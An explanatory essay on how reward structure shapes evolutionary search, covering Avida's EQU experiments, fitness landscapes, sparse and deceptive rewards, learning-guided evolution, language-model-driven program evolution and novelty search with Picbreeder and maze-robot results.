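# How reward structure limits what evolution finds, and the case for richer environments

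## Fitness, reward and purpose in an evolving system

A population evolves when its members leave copies of themselves, the copies carry small inherited errors, and some variants leave more copies than others. None of this requires DNA. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reduced evolution to replication, variation and differential fitness, and a computer can supply all three. Fitness here means the number of offspring a candidate leaves or, where a program assigns offspring, the score that determines that number.

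People run evolution on computers for two reasons. Engineers want designs that would be hard to write by hand. Biologists want speed. Ofria and Wilke, in *Avida*, put the pace at 20,000 generations a day for 10,000 small programs on a desktop computer, whereas a similar experiment with bacteria took more than a decade. In both cases, the population tends to fill up with whatever reproduced best under the conditions it met, which may not be what anyone wanted.

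### One generation of a walking robot

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains the method using the example of a legged robot. A researcher wants the robot to walk and uses evolution to produce its controller, the program that moves the legs. Suppose the controller is a list of twenty numbers, called the genome, which set how far each joint swings and when. The researcher starts with a hundred random lists, and nearly all of them make the robot fall over immediately.

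The computer then begins a loop. It copies the lists it kept from the last round and mutates the copies, for example by nudging one or two numbers in each at random. It scores every copy by running a simulated robot and measuring how far the robot gets before it falls. It selects the lists with the longest distances, deletes the rest, and starts again.

The distance measurement is the fitness function, a formula the researcher writes to score candidates for selection. The software that computes the score is often called the evaluator. Mutations occur regardless of the score, which is the only basis for selection. A robot that lunges two metres and collapses will therefore outscore one that takes a tidy half-metre step, even if the step looks much more like the start of a walk.

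### Breeding and open competition

The robot's loop is artificial selection, and Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding. A breeder has a goal and chooses which animals to mate accordingly.

A computer can also run something closer to natural selection, in which the researcher writes no fitness function. Small programs copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory, and the ones that copy faster become common. One program is fitter than another only in the sense that it leaves more offspring.

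The first successful system of this kind was Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Ofria and Wilke tell its history. Ray seeded the memory with a self-copying program 80 lines long, and when the memory filled up, the system removed the oldest programs to make room. The only pressure was to copy quickly, so genomes shrank. Some programs lost essential parts of their own code and used their neighbours' copies instead. Ray called these programs parasites, and they evolved even though no formula in Tierra gave points for parasitism. Hosts then evolved defences, and the parasites evolved ways around them.

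In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami wanted Tierra's programs to add numbers, which open competition alone would not make them do. He found a way to select for addition without writing a fitness function for the whole program. He monitored each program's inputs and outputs, and gave it extra processor time if an output was the sum of two inputs. As long as the bonus exceeded the time needed to do the sum, programs that could add would copy themselves faster. The programs still competed openly, but Adami now rewarded one particular behavior.

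Much current work also falls between the two modes. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites candidate programs, are breeding in the old sense, with an evaluator fixed in advance. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) lets the scoring rules themselves evolve. Each individual in the population is a reward function, written as Python code, paired with a policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) trained on it. The system tests every policy under every reward function. A pair survives only if its policy beats all the others, and a policy that acts at random, on the pair's own reward function. One language model then picks parents and proposes changes, and another writes the new code. Google DeepMind's researchers set the rule for survival, but it doesn't specify any behaviour they want.

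### Four things to keep apart

Discussions of evolving systems tend to confuse fitness, environmental reward, the target task and inner reward. An environmental reward is a resource that a candidate gets by doing something in its world and that raises its fitness. The target task is what the researcher hopes will evolve, whether or not it is rewarded. An inner reward is a signal inside an agent that the agent learns from during its life.

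A simulation that Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, describe is handy for pulling them apart. Round agents roam a flat arena and eat. Each piece of food adds one unit of energy, while living and moving use energy up. At every time step an agent has some chance of producing a child, which rises with its energy, and some chance of dying, which rises with hunger and age. Children inherit two numbers from their parent, with mutations: a weight on eating and a weight on moving. Together these define the child's inner reward,

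$$r = w_{food} \times \text{food eaten} + 0.01 \times w_{act} \times \text{motor effort},$$

and the child spends its life learning to get more of it. Its children are its fitness, and the energy in food is its environmental reward. Kanagawa and Doya set the agents no target task.

Suppose somebody now adds a purpose, hoping to see agents that patrol the walls, but doesn't change the simulation. The agents will eat, learn and breed as before, and patrolling will spread only if it happens to bring them more food or space.

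We could also cut the energy in a piece of food from 1 unit to 0.2, the value that Kanagawa and Doya gave to a second, poorer kind of food. This changes the environmental reward, but an agent with a weight of 4 on that food still gets an inner reward of 4 for eating it. If the agent can find five times as many pieces for the same effort, it will also have about as many children as before.

Fitness can also vary while energy and reward stay the same. When an agent gives birth, the simulation tries ten spots near the parent, and the birth fails if all ten are occupied. An agent in a crowded area can therefore leave fewer children than an agent elsewhere with the same energy and inner rewards.

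The inner reward is the awkward case because it steers behaviour, which feeds back into everything else. But it can vary a good deal with little loss of fitness. In a smaller arena with plentiful food, the reward weight on movement showed no clear trend, and Kanagawa and Doya guess that selection there was too weak. If so, agents with quite different inner rewards left about the same number of children. Even in the standard arena, two of five runs ended with a strong positive reward for movement, although moving uses energy.

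Other simulations also separate reward from fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found that the best inner reward for their agents penalised thirst, although drinking added nothing directly to fitness. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) built a grid world where individuals rest, harvest or divide, with no outside rule for selecting winners. They warn that an individual can learn to repeat a division that brings a local benefit, even when doing so has bad ecological consequences.

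### Solutions that exist and solutions that selection can reach

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed the fitness landscape, a picture that biologists still use. Each possible genome is a point on a map, neighbouring points differ by a single mutation, and the height of each point is that genome's fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, toward fitter genomes.

Wright saw immediately that a population that only climbs toward higher fitness can get stuck. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", and it may stay there even if there are higher peaks across the valleys. A solution far better than anything the population has can exist while every route to it starts with a drop in fitness.

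Biologists call a path of mutations accessible if fitness rises at every step. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 study by Weinreich and colleagues of five mutations in a bacterial gene that together give strong antibiotic resistance. Weinreich's team built all 32 combinations of these mutations. The five mutations can arrive in 120 orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them.

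Fifteen mutations separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus from that of the first Omicron variant, and they could have occurred in about 1.3 trillion orders. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) cites the finding that none of these orders improves the protein's binding at every step. Omicron evolved anyway, so either the virus took a detour or its fitness depended on more than binding strength.

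How bad can it get in principle? Krug and Oros work through the most chaotic case, where every genome's fitness is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. Take a start and a target that lie $\ell$ mutations apart, with the target fitter by $\beta$. A direct path, one where each step brings the target closer, passes through $\ell-1$ genomes in between. All of these need a fitness somewhere between the two ends, which has probability $\beta^{\ell-1}$. They also need to come in rising order, which is one ordering out of $(\ell-1)!$. There are $\ell!$ direct paths, so the expected number of accessible ones is

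$$\ell! \times \frac{\beta^{\ell-1}}{(\ell-1)!} = \ell\,\beta^{\ell-1}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, that comes to about 3.9 accessible paths for a target 10 mutations away and about 0.003 for a target 100 mutations away.

However, a lineage can also take detours, by undoing a mutation or passing through some third variant. These detours are so numerous that even on these random landscapes, distant targets become accessible once the gap in fitness is large enough. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher doubted Wright's premise from the start. He argued that in a space with very many dimensions, most places that look like peaks should have some direction that still leads up. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone is a poor predictor of whether a population can reach high fitness. Researchers have measured a few large landscapes, including one for a bacterial enzyme, that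 are both very rugged and easy to navigate.

A population also won't necessarily take an accessible path. Srivastava and colleagues use "reachability" to mean the probability of arriving at a genome by uphill steps from a given start. In one family of model landscapes, allowing more variants at each position created more accessible paths to the highest peak but lowered the probability of reaching it, because the number of ways to end up elsewhere grew faster. These models leave out some things real populations can do, such as drifting downhill for a while, so they understate what evolution can do.

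The heights on a fitness landscape depend on what the environment rewards, so unlike the heights of real mountains, they can change when the rewards do. If a researcher starts to reward a new behavior, every genome that produces it gains fitness, and a valley can become a slope even though the genomes and the mutations that connect them stay the same.

### Avida and the EQU function

Researchers have tested this most directly in Avida, software that Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began in 1993 as a successor to Tierra. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) calls Avida the most widely used digital system for studying evolution.

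An Avida organism is a short program running on its own virtual processor. Its genome is a circular sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Any sequence is valid, so a mutation can make a program useless but never invalid. The organism has to copy itself one instruction at a time, and it makes errors. In the experiments reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), each instruction had a 0.25% chance of being miscopied, and each genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. For the 50-instruction ancestor, that averages 0.225 mutations per birth. The world had room for 3,600 organisms. A newborn was placed at random in its parent's cell or one of the eight around it and killed any organism already there, so organisms ultimately competed for space.

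Processor time determines which organisms outcompete others in Avida. Each organism has a "merit", and an organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Organisms raise their merit by reading 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logic function. Avida checks only the output, so organisms can compute it by any method. The bonus takes effect for both parent and offspring after the organism divides, so a program that computes the functions correctly but never reproduces gains nothing.

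Only one of the 26 instructions, NAND ("not and"), performs logic. It returns 0 when both input bits are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. Any other logic function can be built from NANDs. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions and doubled the reward for each extra NAND that a function needs.

| Function | Output bit is 1 when | Fewest NANDs | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
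| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one of A and B is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

The multipliers compound, but an organism receives each one only once in its lifetime. An organism that performs all nine functions has its merit multiplied by 2²⁵, or about 33 million. Its fitness is its merit times its replication efficiency, which is its genome length divided by the processor time it uses over its life cycle.

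EQU ("equals") is the hardest of the nine functions and the one that Lenski and colleagues wanted to see evolve. It needs at least five NANDs, plus other instructions to fetch the inputs, move intermediate results and output the answer. An organism gets no reward for EQU if even one of the 32 output bits is wrong. The ancestor performs no logic, and no single mutation enables it to perform even the easiest function in the table.

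In Avida, the target task is EQU, the environmental reward is processor time, and fitness is the rate of replication. Inner reward doesn't apply, because these organisms don't learn during their lives. EQU is possible, since Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program that performs it, although that program cannot copy itself. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length alone, and EQU never evolved in the runs where it was the only function rewarded.

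The claim about sparse reward is that when an environment rewards only the finished target, or something very near it, almost all candidates score the same, so selection can reach only the few solutions a lucky mutation or two away. The case for richer environments is that many other ways to gain fitness can take a population much further, even if nobody connects them with the target, because traits that evolve for those other rewards can later serve as parts of it.

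## Why a sparse reward leaves most solutions out of reach

The argument against sparse reward has four premises:

1. Selection depends only on differences in fitness that exist now. A mutation that will be useful in fifty generations has no advantage today.
2. If only the finished target pays, all other candidates are equally fit, including the ones that are nearly there.
3. Mutation moves in small steps, usually one or two changes at a time.
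4. There are vastly more possible genomes than a population will ever try.

If all four premises hold, a population has no way to work toward a distant target and almost no chance of hitting it by luck. This argument doesn't assume that reward rises in the wrong direction, which is a different problem. None of the premises is exactly true of real evolution, but a toy problem where they do hold gives an idea of the numbers.

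### A 50-bit string under three reward schemes

A target string of fifty 1s is one of 2⁵⁰ possible 50-bit strings, or about 1.1 quadrillion. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) describes one of the simplest evolutionary algorithms. It starts with one random string. In each trial, it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/50, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

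Suppose every correct bit earns a point. When $k$ of the $n$ bits are still wrong, there is a probability of about $k/(en)$ that a trial corrects one of them and leaves the rest alone, so the next improvement takes about $en/k$ trials. These waits add up to roughly $e\,n \ln n$ trials, or 532 for 50 bits. A more precise formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 443.

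Now suppose that only the complete string earns anything. Every copy ties with its parent, so the algorithm always keeps the copy and the string wanders at random. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derived the exact expected number of trials for a mutation probability $p$:

$$E[T] = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \frac{1}{1-(1-2p)^{j}}.$$

For our string this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ trials. A computer testing a million strings a second would need 56 years. Guessing at random would be faster, at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ trials, because about 36% of the algorithm's copies have no mutation and waste a trial.

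The intermediate scheme divides the string into five blocks of ten bits and pays a point for each complete block, so nine correct bits out of ten earn nothing. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest analysed rewards of this type in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, for a slightly different algorithm that flips exactly one random bit per trial. If one block takes $E$ trials, then $N$ blocks take about $E \times N(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N)$, because mutations in finished blocks are wasted. For eight blocks of eight bits, the formula predicted 6,549 trials, and their 200 runs averaged 6,179. For five blocks of ten, it gives about 13,000. Doerr's algorithm would need perhaps twice that, mostly because it discards copies that break a finished block.

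| What earns reward | Expected trials for 50 bits |
|---|---|
| Each correct bit | about 440 |
| Each complete block of ten | about 13,000 |
| The complete string only | about 1,800,000,000,000,000 |

Each block of ten bits is a small sparse-reward problem, but it has only 1,024 possibilities, so blind search solves it quickly. The number of trials depends mainly on the widest gap without any reward. With two blocks of 25 bits instead of five of ten, the same formula gives about 100 million trials.

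These figures assume a fixed length, an exact score and a single lineage without recombination. They also assume that a correct bit or block stays correct regardless of the rest of the string. A larger and more lifelike search can do worse. In Mitchell and colleagues' test on the eight-block problem, a population with recombination took 61,334 trials on average. Once one string completed a block, its descendants took over the population, which also spread the wrong bits in the rest of that string.

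The argument's most favourable assumption is that there is only one solution. If a billion strings scattered at random through the space also worked, blind search would need only about a million trials. So we can't conclude much from the number of possible genomes without also knowing how many of them solve the task, which nobody knows for most interesting tasks.

### What happened when only EQU paid

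Nobody knew it for Avida either, so the EQU experiments are a better test than a string of bits. Lenski and colleagues changed which functions earned processor time and kept everything else the same. Each population ran for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the ancestor.

| Functions that paid | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
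| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, one for each way of leaving out one or two simpler functions, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so it didn't depend on any particular simpler function or pair. Chance could explain the difference between 46% and 34% (p = 0.08), but not the difference between 46% and zero.

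The EQU-only populations tested 21.5 million genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for every function, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations faster. A lack of trials therefore doesn't explain their failure. Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6% per population, so they don't prove that EQU is impossible under these conditions.

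Lenski and colleagues also traced how EQU arose. In the population they studied most closely, the first organism to perform it came 111 mutational steps after the ancestor. Its genome had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. But 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions that the organism was already performing, so selection had been preserving many of the instructions EQU needed before EQU appeared.

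In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first organism with EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, and in the other four by two. But the parents already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, and other rewards had helped to build their genomes. Sixteen mutations to the ancestor could in principle have produced EQU, but the actual lineages took between 51 and 721 steps.

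### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a target that can be built from simpler functions and then rewarding those too. Casey Luskin, an advocate of intelligent design, went further, writing that the environment seemed "literally pre-programmed to evolve the desired phenotype", since the programmers knew that five primitive logic operations were enough for EQU. *Desperately Dissing Avida* (2005), a post on the Panda's Thumb blog defending the study, replied that the programmers had no idea whether EQU could evolve in Avida at all.

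Lenski and colleagues respond to the objection that they stacked the deck by rewarding simpler functions. They reply that useful simpler functions are "precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and that EQU never evolved when those functions went unrewarded. I think this fully defends the claim about sparse reward, because the experiment varied whether simpler functions were rewarded.

 It does less for the broader claim about rich environments. The pay rose with the number of NANDs a function needed, so the rewards formed a graded path toward the target even though nobody paid an organism for resembling EQU. The experiment can't tell us how often a world that nobody designed would contain such a path. It also leaves a gap between six paid simpler functions and none, where Lenski and colleagues ran no populations. (In later Avida work with parasites, EQU evolved even though harder functions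 paid no more than easy ones.)

*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, a critique of Avida's default settings, also objects to the size of the rewards, because a beneficial mutation there can raise fitness 32-fold, which is extremely rare in nature. In its experiments, chance dominated the fate of mutations that raised fitness by about 20% or less, and selection had no visible effect on those that raised it by less than 7.5 to 10%. These thresholds are much higher than standard population genetics would predict for a population of thousands, so they may be peculiar to Avida. But every finite population has some threshold, and a partial reward below it has practically the same effect as no reward.

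### Drift and harmful mutations

Mutations that make no difference to fitness can spread by chance, and this neutral drift could in principle carry a population to a distant target. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) calculated how long that takes for a genetic sequence when only the target improves fitness. Unless the target covers an enormous share of the possible sequences, the expected time grows exponentially with sequence length, even if the population starts only a few mutations away.

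Being close to the solution helps little when the reward is sparse. If 45 bits of the 50-bit string are correct, 45 of the 50 possible single flips move it further from the solution and only five move it closer. Without a reward for keeping the correct bits, drift returns the string to about half correct.

A process that keeps producing fresh starting sequences a few mutations from the target, such as gene duplication, can get around this problem. Most attempts will drift away, but one will probably succeed in a reasonable time. For a string with three wrong bits, about one copy in 320,000 corrects all three at once and changes nothing else. A population that keeps copying that string will therefore reach the target, whereas a single lineage that drifts away from the string probably won't.

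Populations can also lose fitness for a while. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation just before EQU destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, and the next mutation in the line produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in the first organism with EQU, and EQU disappeared. Five of the 23 successful lineages had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in three of them EQU depended on it.

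Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, found this less surprising than it looks. A harmful mutation that arises at rate $\mu_1$ and reduces fitness by a fraction $s$ lasts about $1/s$ generations, during which a second mutation can rescue it at rate $\mu_2$. Useful pairs therefore appear at a rate of about $\mu_1\mu_2/s$ per organism.

In Avida, the chance that a given instruction mutates into another particular instruction is 1 in 10,000 per copy. With 3,600 organisms, 16,000 generations and a first mutation that halves fitness, a specific pair of mutations should turn up about once per run. A specific chain of two such harmful mutations followed by a good one should turn up about once in 4,000 runs. There are many possible chains, so evolution will sometimes get through more than one harmful mutation, but the odds fall quickly with each extra step. Barton and Zuidema add that most real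 organisms have much lower mutation rates at each site, so even the pairs would be unlikely.

Crossing short fitness valleys still seems to matter. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared unrestricted digital populations with ones that could not keep harmful mutations, and the unrestricted populations reached higher fitness. Selection depends only on present fitness, as the argument requires, but other processes also change a population.

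### Learning as a source of partial reward

Learning can give near misses some reward even when the environment rewards only the finished target. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with 20 genes, each controlling one connection in a small neural network. Only one of the roughly one million possible wiring patterns was useful. A gene could be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ? (connection set by learning). Organisms learned by trying random settings for all their ?s until they found the right pattern.

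The simulation had 1,000 organisms, and each could make up to 1,000 guesses. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, write the fitness of an organism that succeeds after $g$ guesses as

$$w = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000-g)}{1000}.$$

An organism born with the right pattern has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. If ten genes are correct and the other ten are ?s, whose settings the organism must guess, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right and the organism's expected fitness is about 8. With only five ?s, it needs about 32 guesses on average and its fitness is above 19. A single wrong fixed gene leaves its fitness at 1. Learning therefore gives selection a gradient toward the right pattern, although children inherit only the genes and none of the learned settings. According to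 *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness in the simulation reached about 11.6 after 50 generations.

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. Santos and colleagues repeated the simulations and found that it sometimes does, with 14 of 100 non-learning populations of the same size acquiring the right genotype within 150 generations. Blind guessing would succeed about as often, since 1,000 organisms over 150 generations make 150,000 tries at odds of one in a million. The result therefore still fits the argument about sparse reward.

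They also point out that a thousand learning organisms with a thousand guesses each make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are wiring patterns. A non-learning population of 100,000 took only 28 generations on average when it succeeded. If the genome grows from 20 genes to 30 while the number of guesses stays at 1,000, even the learners need more than 1,000 generations.

The number of guesses therefore limits how much learning by random guessing can widen the target. A thousand guesses cover about ten unknown bits, however long the genome is. For our 50-bit string with half its bits left to learning, each organism would need on the order of 33 million guesses. A guess may take far fewer resources than a whole organism, which was Hinton and Nowlan's point, and a better learning method could do more with each one. But the organism must also be able to recognise the right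 pattern when it finds it, as they note, and that ability has to come from somewhere before learning can help.

### When a language model proposes the changes

A language model doesn't have to search in small steps. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, EvoPrompting, that replaced random bit flips with a model's code edits. A model can rewrite half a program at once, or write a new one from the task description without a parent. If it does this well enough, evolution may not add much.

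In October 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues tested this in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran each of three evolutionary methods on each of five tasks, from 40 separate starts of 200 rounds each. For comparison, they had the same model write 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone. Such comparisons usually give both sides the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt also contains the program to improve and some of its predecessors, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an independent one.

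With equal tokens, and after removing programs that exploited faults in the scoring, evolution did at most 5% better than fresh attempts on 12 of the 15 combinations, which covered four of the five tasks. On one of those 12 it did slightly worse. On the other three combinations, all on the Heilbronn problem, it did 23 to 28% better. The task there is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem has a long path of improvements, so editing a good program continues to produce better ones.

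The margins also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-5 mini, evolution won by an average of 30% on the three tasks tested, and by more than 50% on one of them. The main comparison probably understates what evolution can do with a larger budget, because it stops while the evolutionary runs are still improving and independent sampling has nearly levelled off. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same team also found a task on which the method that looked worst with one start was the best with forty.

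All five tasks give partial scores, so none of this tests sparse reward directly. It does show that the small-steps premise can fail badly. If a model has a reasonable chance of writing the whole solution in one attempt, the search doesn't need a path of rewarded intermediates. Sparse reward becomes a problem again when that chance is tiny. Suppose a solution needs five separate ideas, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in an attempt. All five will appear together about once in 3.2 million attempts. If each idea raises the score by itself, and the search keeps the ideas it finds, it should find all five in fewer than 50 attempts on average.

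Language models can also use information that is unavailable to random mutation. *EvoX* (2026) describes a general set-up in which the evaluator returns logs and other feedback along with the score. Two failed programs may both score zero, but if one crashed on the first line and the other gave a wrong answer at the last step, the model can use the logs to choose which one is worth repairing.

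## When reward points away from the solution

A reward is deceptive when it rises along paths that lead away from what the researcher wants, so a population can earn plenty of reward while moving away from the target. This differs from sparse reward, which gives selection no direction to follow, as in the Avida populations that never evolved EQU when nothing else earned reward.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. The way out is to push your fingers together first, and a score for how far apart they are would count that as a step backward. (Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" more loosely than this, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time. That would take in many sparse rewards too.)

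### A small trap function

Suppose Doerr's simple algorithm searches four-bit strings for the target 1111, now flipping each bit with probability 1/4. The target scores 5, and every other string scores one point per zero, so 0000 scores 4 and 0111 scores 1.

A search that starts at 0111 is one flip from the target. The chance that only the 0 flips is about 11%. The chance that only one of the three 1s flips is about 32%, and the algorithm accepts that copy too, because it has one more zero. A few more such steps lead to 0000. From there only 1111 scores higher, so all four bits must flip in the same copy, which takes 256 trials on average. If 1111 were the only rewarded string, the same algorithm would need about 22 trials, and random guessing would need 16.

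A deceptive reward can be far worse than no reward before the solution, and the gap grows rapidly with string length. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2020) puts the expected time to solve a trap of $n$ bits on the order of $n^n$ trials. For 50 bits that is about 10⁸⁵ trials, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁵ when only the complete string is rewarded.

The mutations matter as well as the reward. *Fast Artificial Immune Systems* (2018) analyses an algorithm whose mutations can flip a large part of the string at once. With suitable settings, it solves the trap in time proportional to $n \log n$, the same order that Doerr's algorithm needs when every correct bit is rewarded. The trap happens to suit these mutations because its target is the exact opposite of the decoy.

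### The alien face that became a car

The best-known answer to deception came from Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist then at the University of Central Florida, built with his students. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, the site showed each user 15 variations on an image, and when the user clicked on one, it produced 15 mutated versions of that one. A small network of mathematical functions drew each picture, and the mutations changed the network. Users could also continue from images that others had published.

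In 2007 Stanley picked an image of an alien face and began to breed from it. By chance the round eyes moved lower, until they looked like wheels. He kept going and ended up with a sports car. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to select the face, which doesn't look like one. When Stanley traced the ancestry of other striking images on the site, he found that nearly all of them had come from images that looked quite different.

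Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether evolution could find such images when they were the explicit goal. They took six Picbreeder images as targets and ran the same evolutionary software, but selected the pictures that matched the target most closely, pixel by pixel. Each run had 150 pictures per generation instead of 15, and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

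| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Automated runs that matched it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The one run that reached the Eye took 4,840 generations. The successful copies were bloated, with the average network for the Crescent having 20 functions, compared with 7 in the original. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance might not help, because the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and an accurate measure would penalise them.

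The comparison is lopsided, though, because Woolley and Stanley chose the skull from among the images users had already found. Picbreeder produced it once, and nobody knows how many reruns it would take to produce another. They reply that the site keeps producing interesting images of some kind, which is a fair defence of Picbreeder but doesn't help someone who needs a particular image. The experiment is much stronger evidence for the narrower point that resemblance to the skull was a bad guide to which images would lead to it.

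### Novelty search, step by step

People on Picbreeder selected what interested them. Stanley and his student Joel Lehman wanted an automatic stand-in for that, and they chose novelty. Their algorithm, novelty search, replaces the fitness function with a score for behaving differently from earlier candidates:

1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, this can be the two coordinates of the place where it stops.
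2. Measure the distance between this behaviour and those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates.
3. Average the distances to the $k$ nearest behaviours. This is the novelty score,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of candidate $x$.

4. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the candidate to the archive permanently.
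5. Breed from the candidates with the highest scores, mutate the offspring, and repeat. Check each candidate against the goal only to know when to stop.

With $k = 3$, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest predecessors scores 3, and one that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25. If many robots then stop near the second one, stopping there will also earn a low score. The archive keeps the population from returning to places it has already explored.

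In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) set $k$ to 15 and adjusted the threshold automatically, lowering it by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry and raising it by 20% when more than four entries were added in that time.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can avoid trying every genome because a huge number of genomes produce the same behaviour. Many different networks drive a robot into the left-hand wall, but the search counts them all as one stopping place, and an enclosed maze has a limited number of those.

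### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots that had 400 time steps to get through a maze. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. A method called NEAT evolved the neural networks that steered the robots, starting with small networks and gradually adding parts. In the objective-based runs, a robot's fitness was higher the closer it finished to the goal in a straight line. Both maps had dead ends close to the goal, and on the hard map a population had to go through much lower fitness to get out of them. A third set of runs assigned fitness at random.

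| Reward | Medium map solved | Hard map solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty of final position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium map, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed 56,334. On the hard map, rewarding closeness worked no better than a random reward.

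An objective can easily mislead the search in a maze with dead ends beside the goal, so in 2011 Lehman and Stanley added a task that nobody had designed to be deceptive. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network received only two inputs, which registered whether each foot was on the ground. Early robots all fell over, and a reward for distance favoured those that lunged furthest over those that first began to swing their legs rhythmically.

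Over 50 runs with each method, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for objective-based search. The best robot travelled 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with objective-based search. Rhythmic gaits appeared in 80% of the novelty runs, while more than 40% of the objective-based runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps.

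The walking result is harder to interpret than the maze result because the novelty measure used more information than the fitness function. It recorded the robot's position every second, whereas the fitness function used only the distance at the end. Lehman and Stanley say that adding this information to the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of walking. Even if that is true, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the richer description and how much from dropping the objective.

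### Why the ability to learn is hard to evolve

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms could learn from the start. Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) argue that evolving this ability is a highly deceptive problem, because fixed habits bring reward before learning does.

Suppose an animal visits a fork in a path 100 times. Food lies on the left for the first 60 visits and on the right for the last 40. An animal that always turns left eats 60 times. One that starts on the left and changes sides whenever it finds nothing eats 99 times. But a half-evolved learner, whose connections change after each visit in no useful way, may choose roughly at random and eat about 50 times. Selection for food will therefore favour the fixed habit over early forms of learning.

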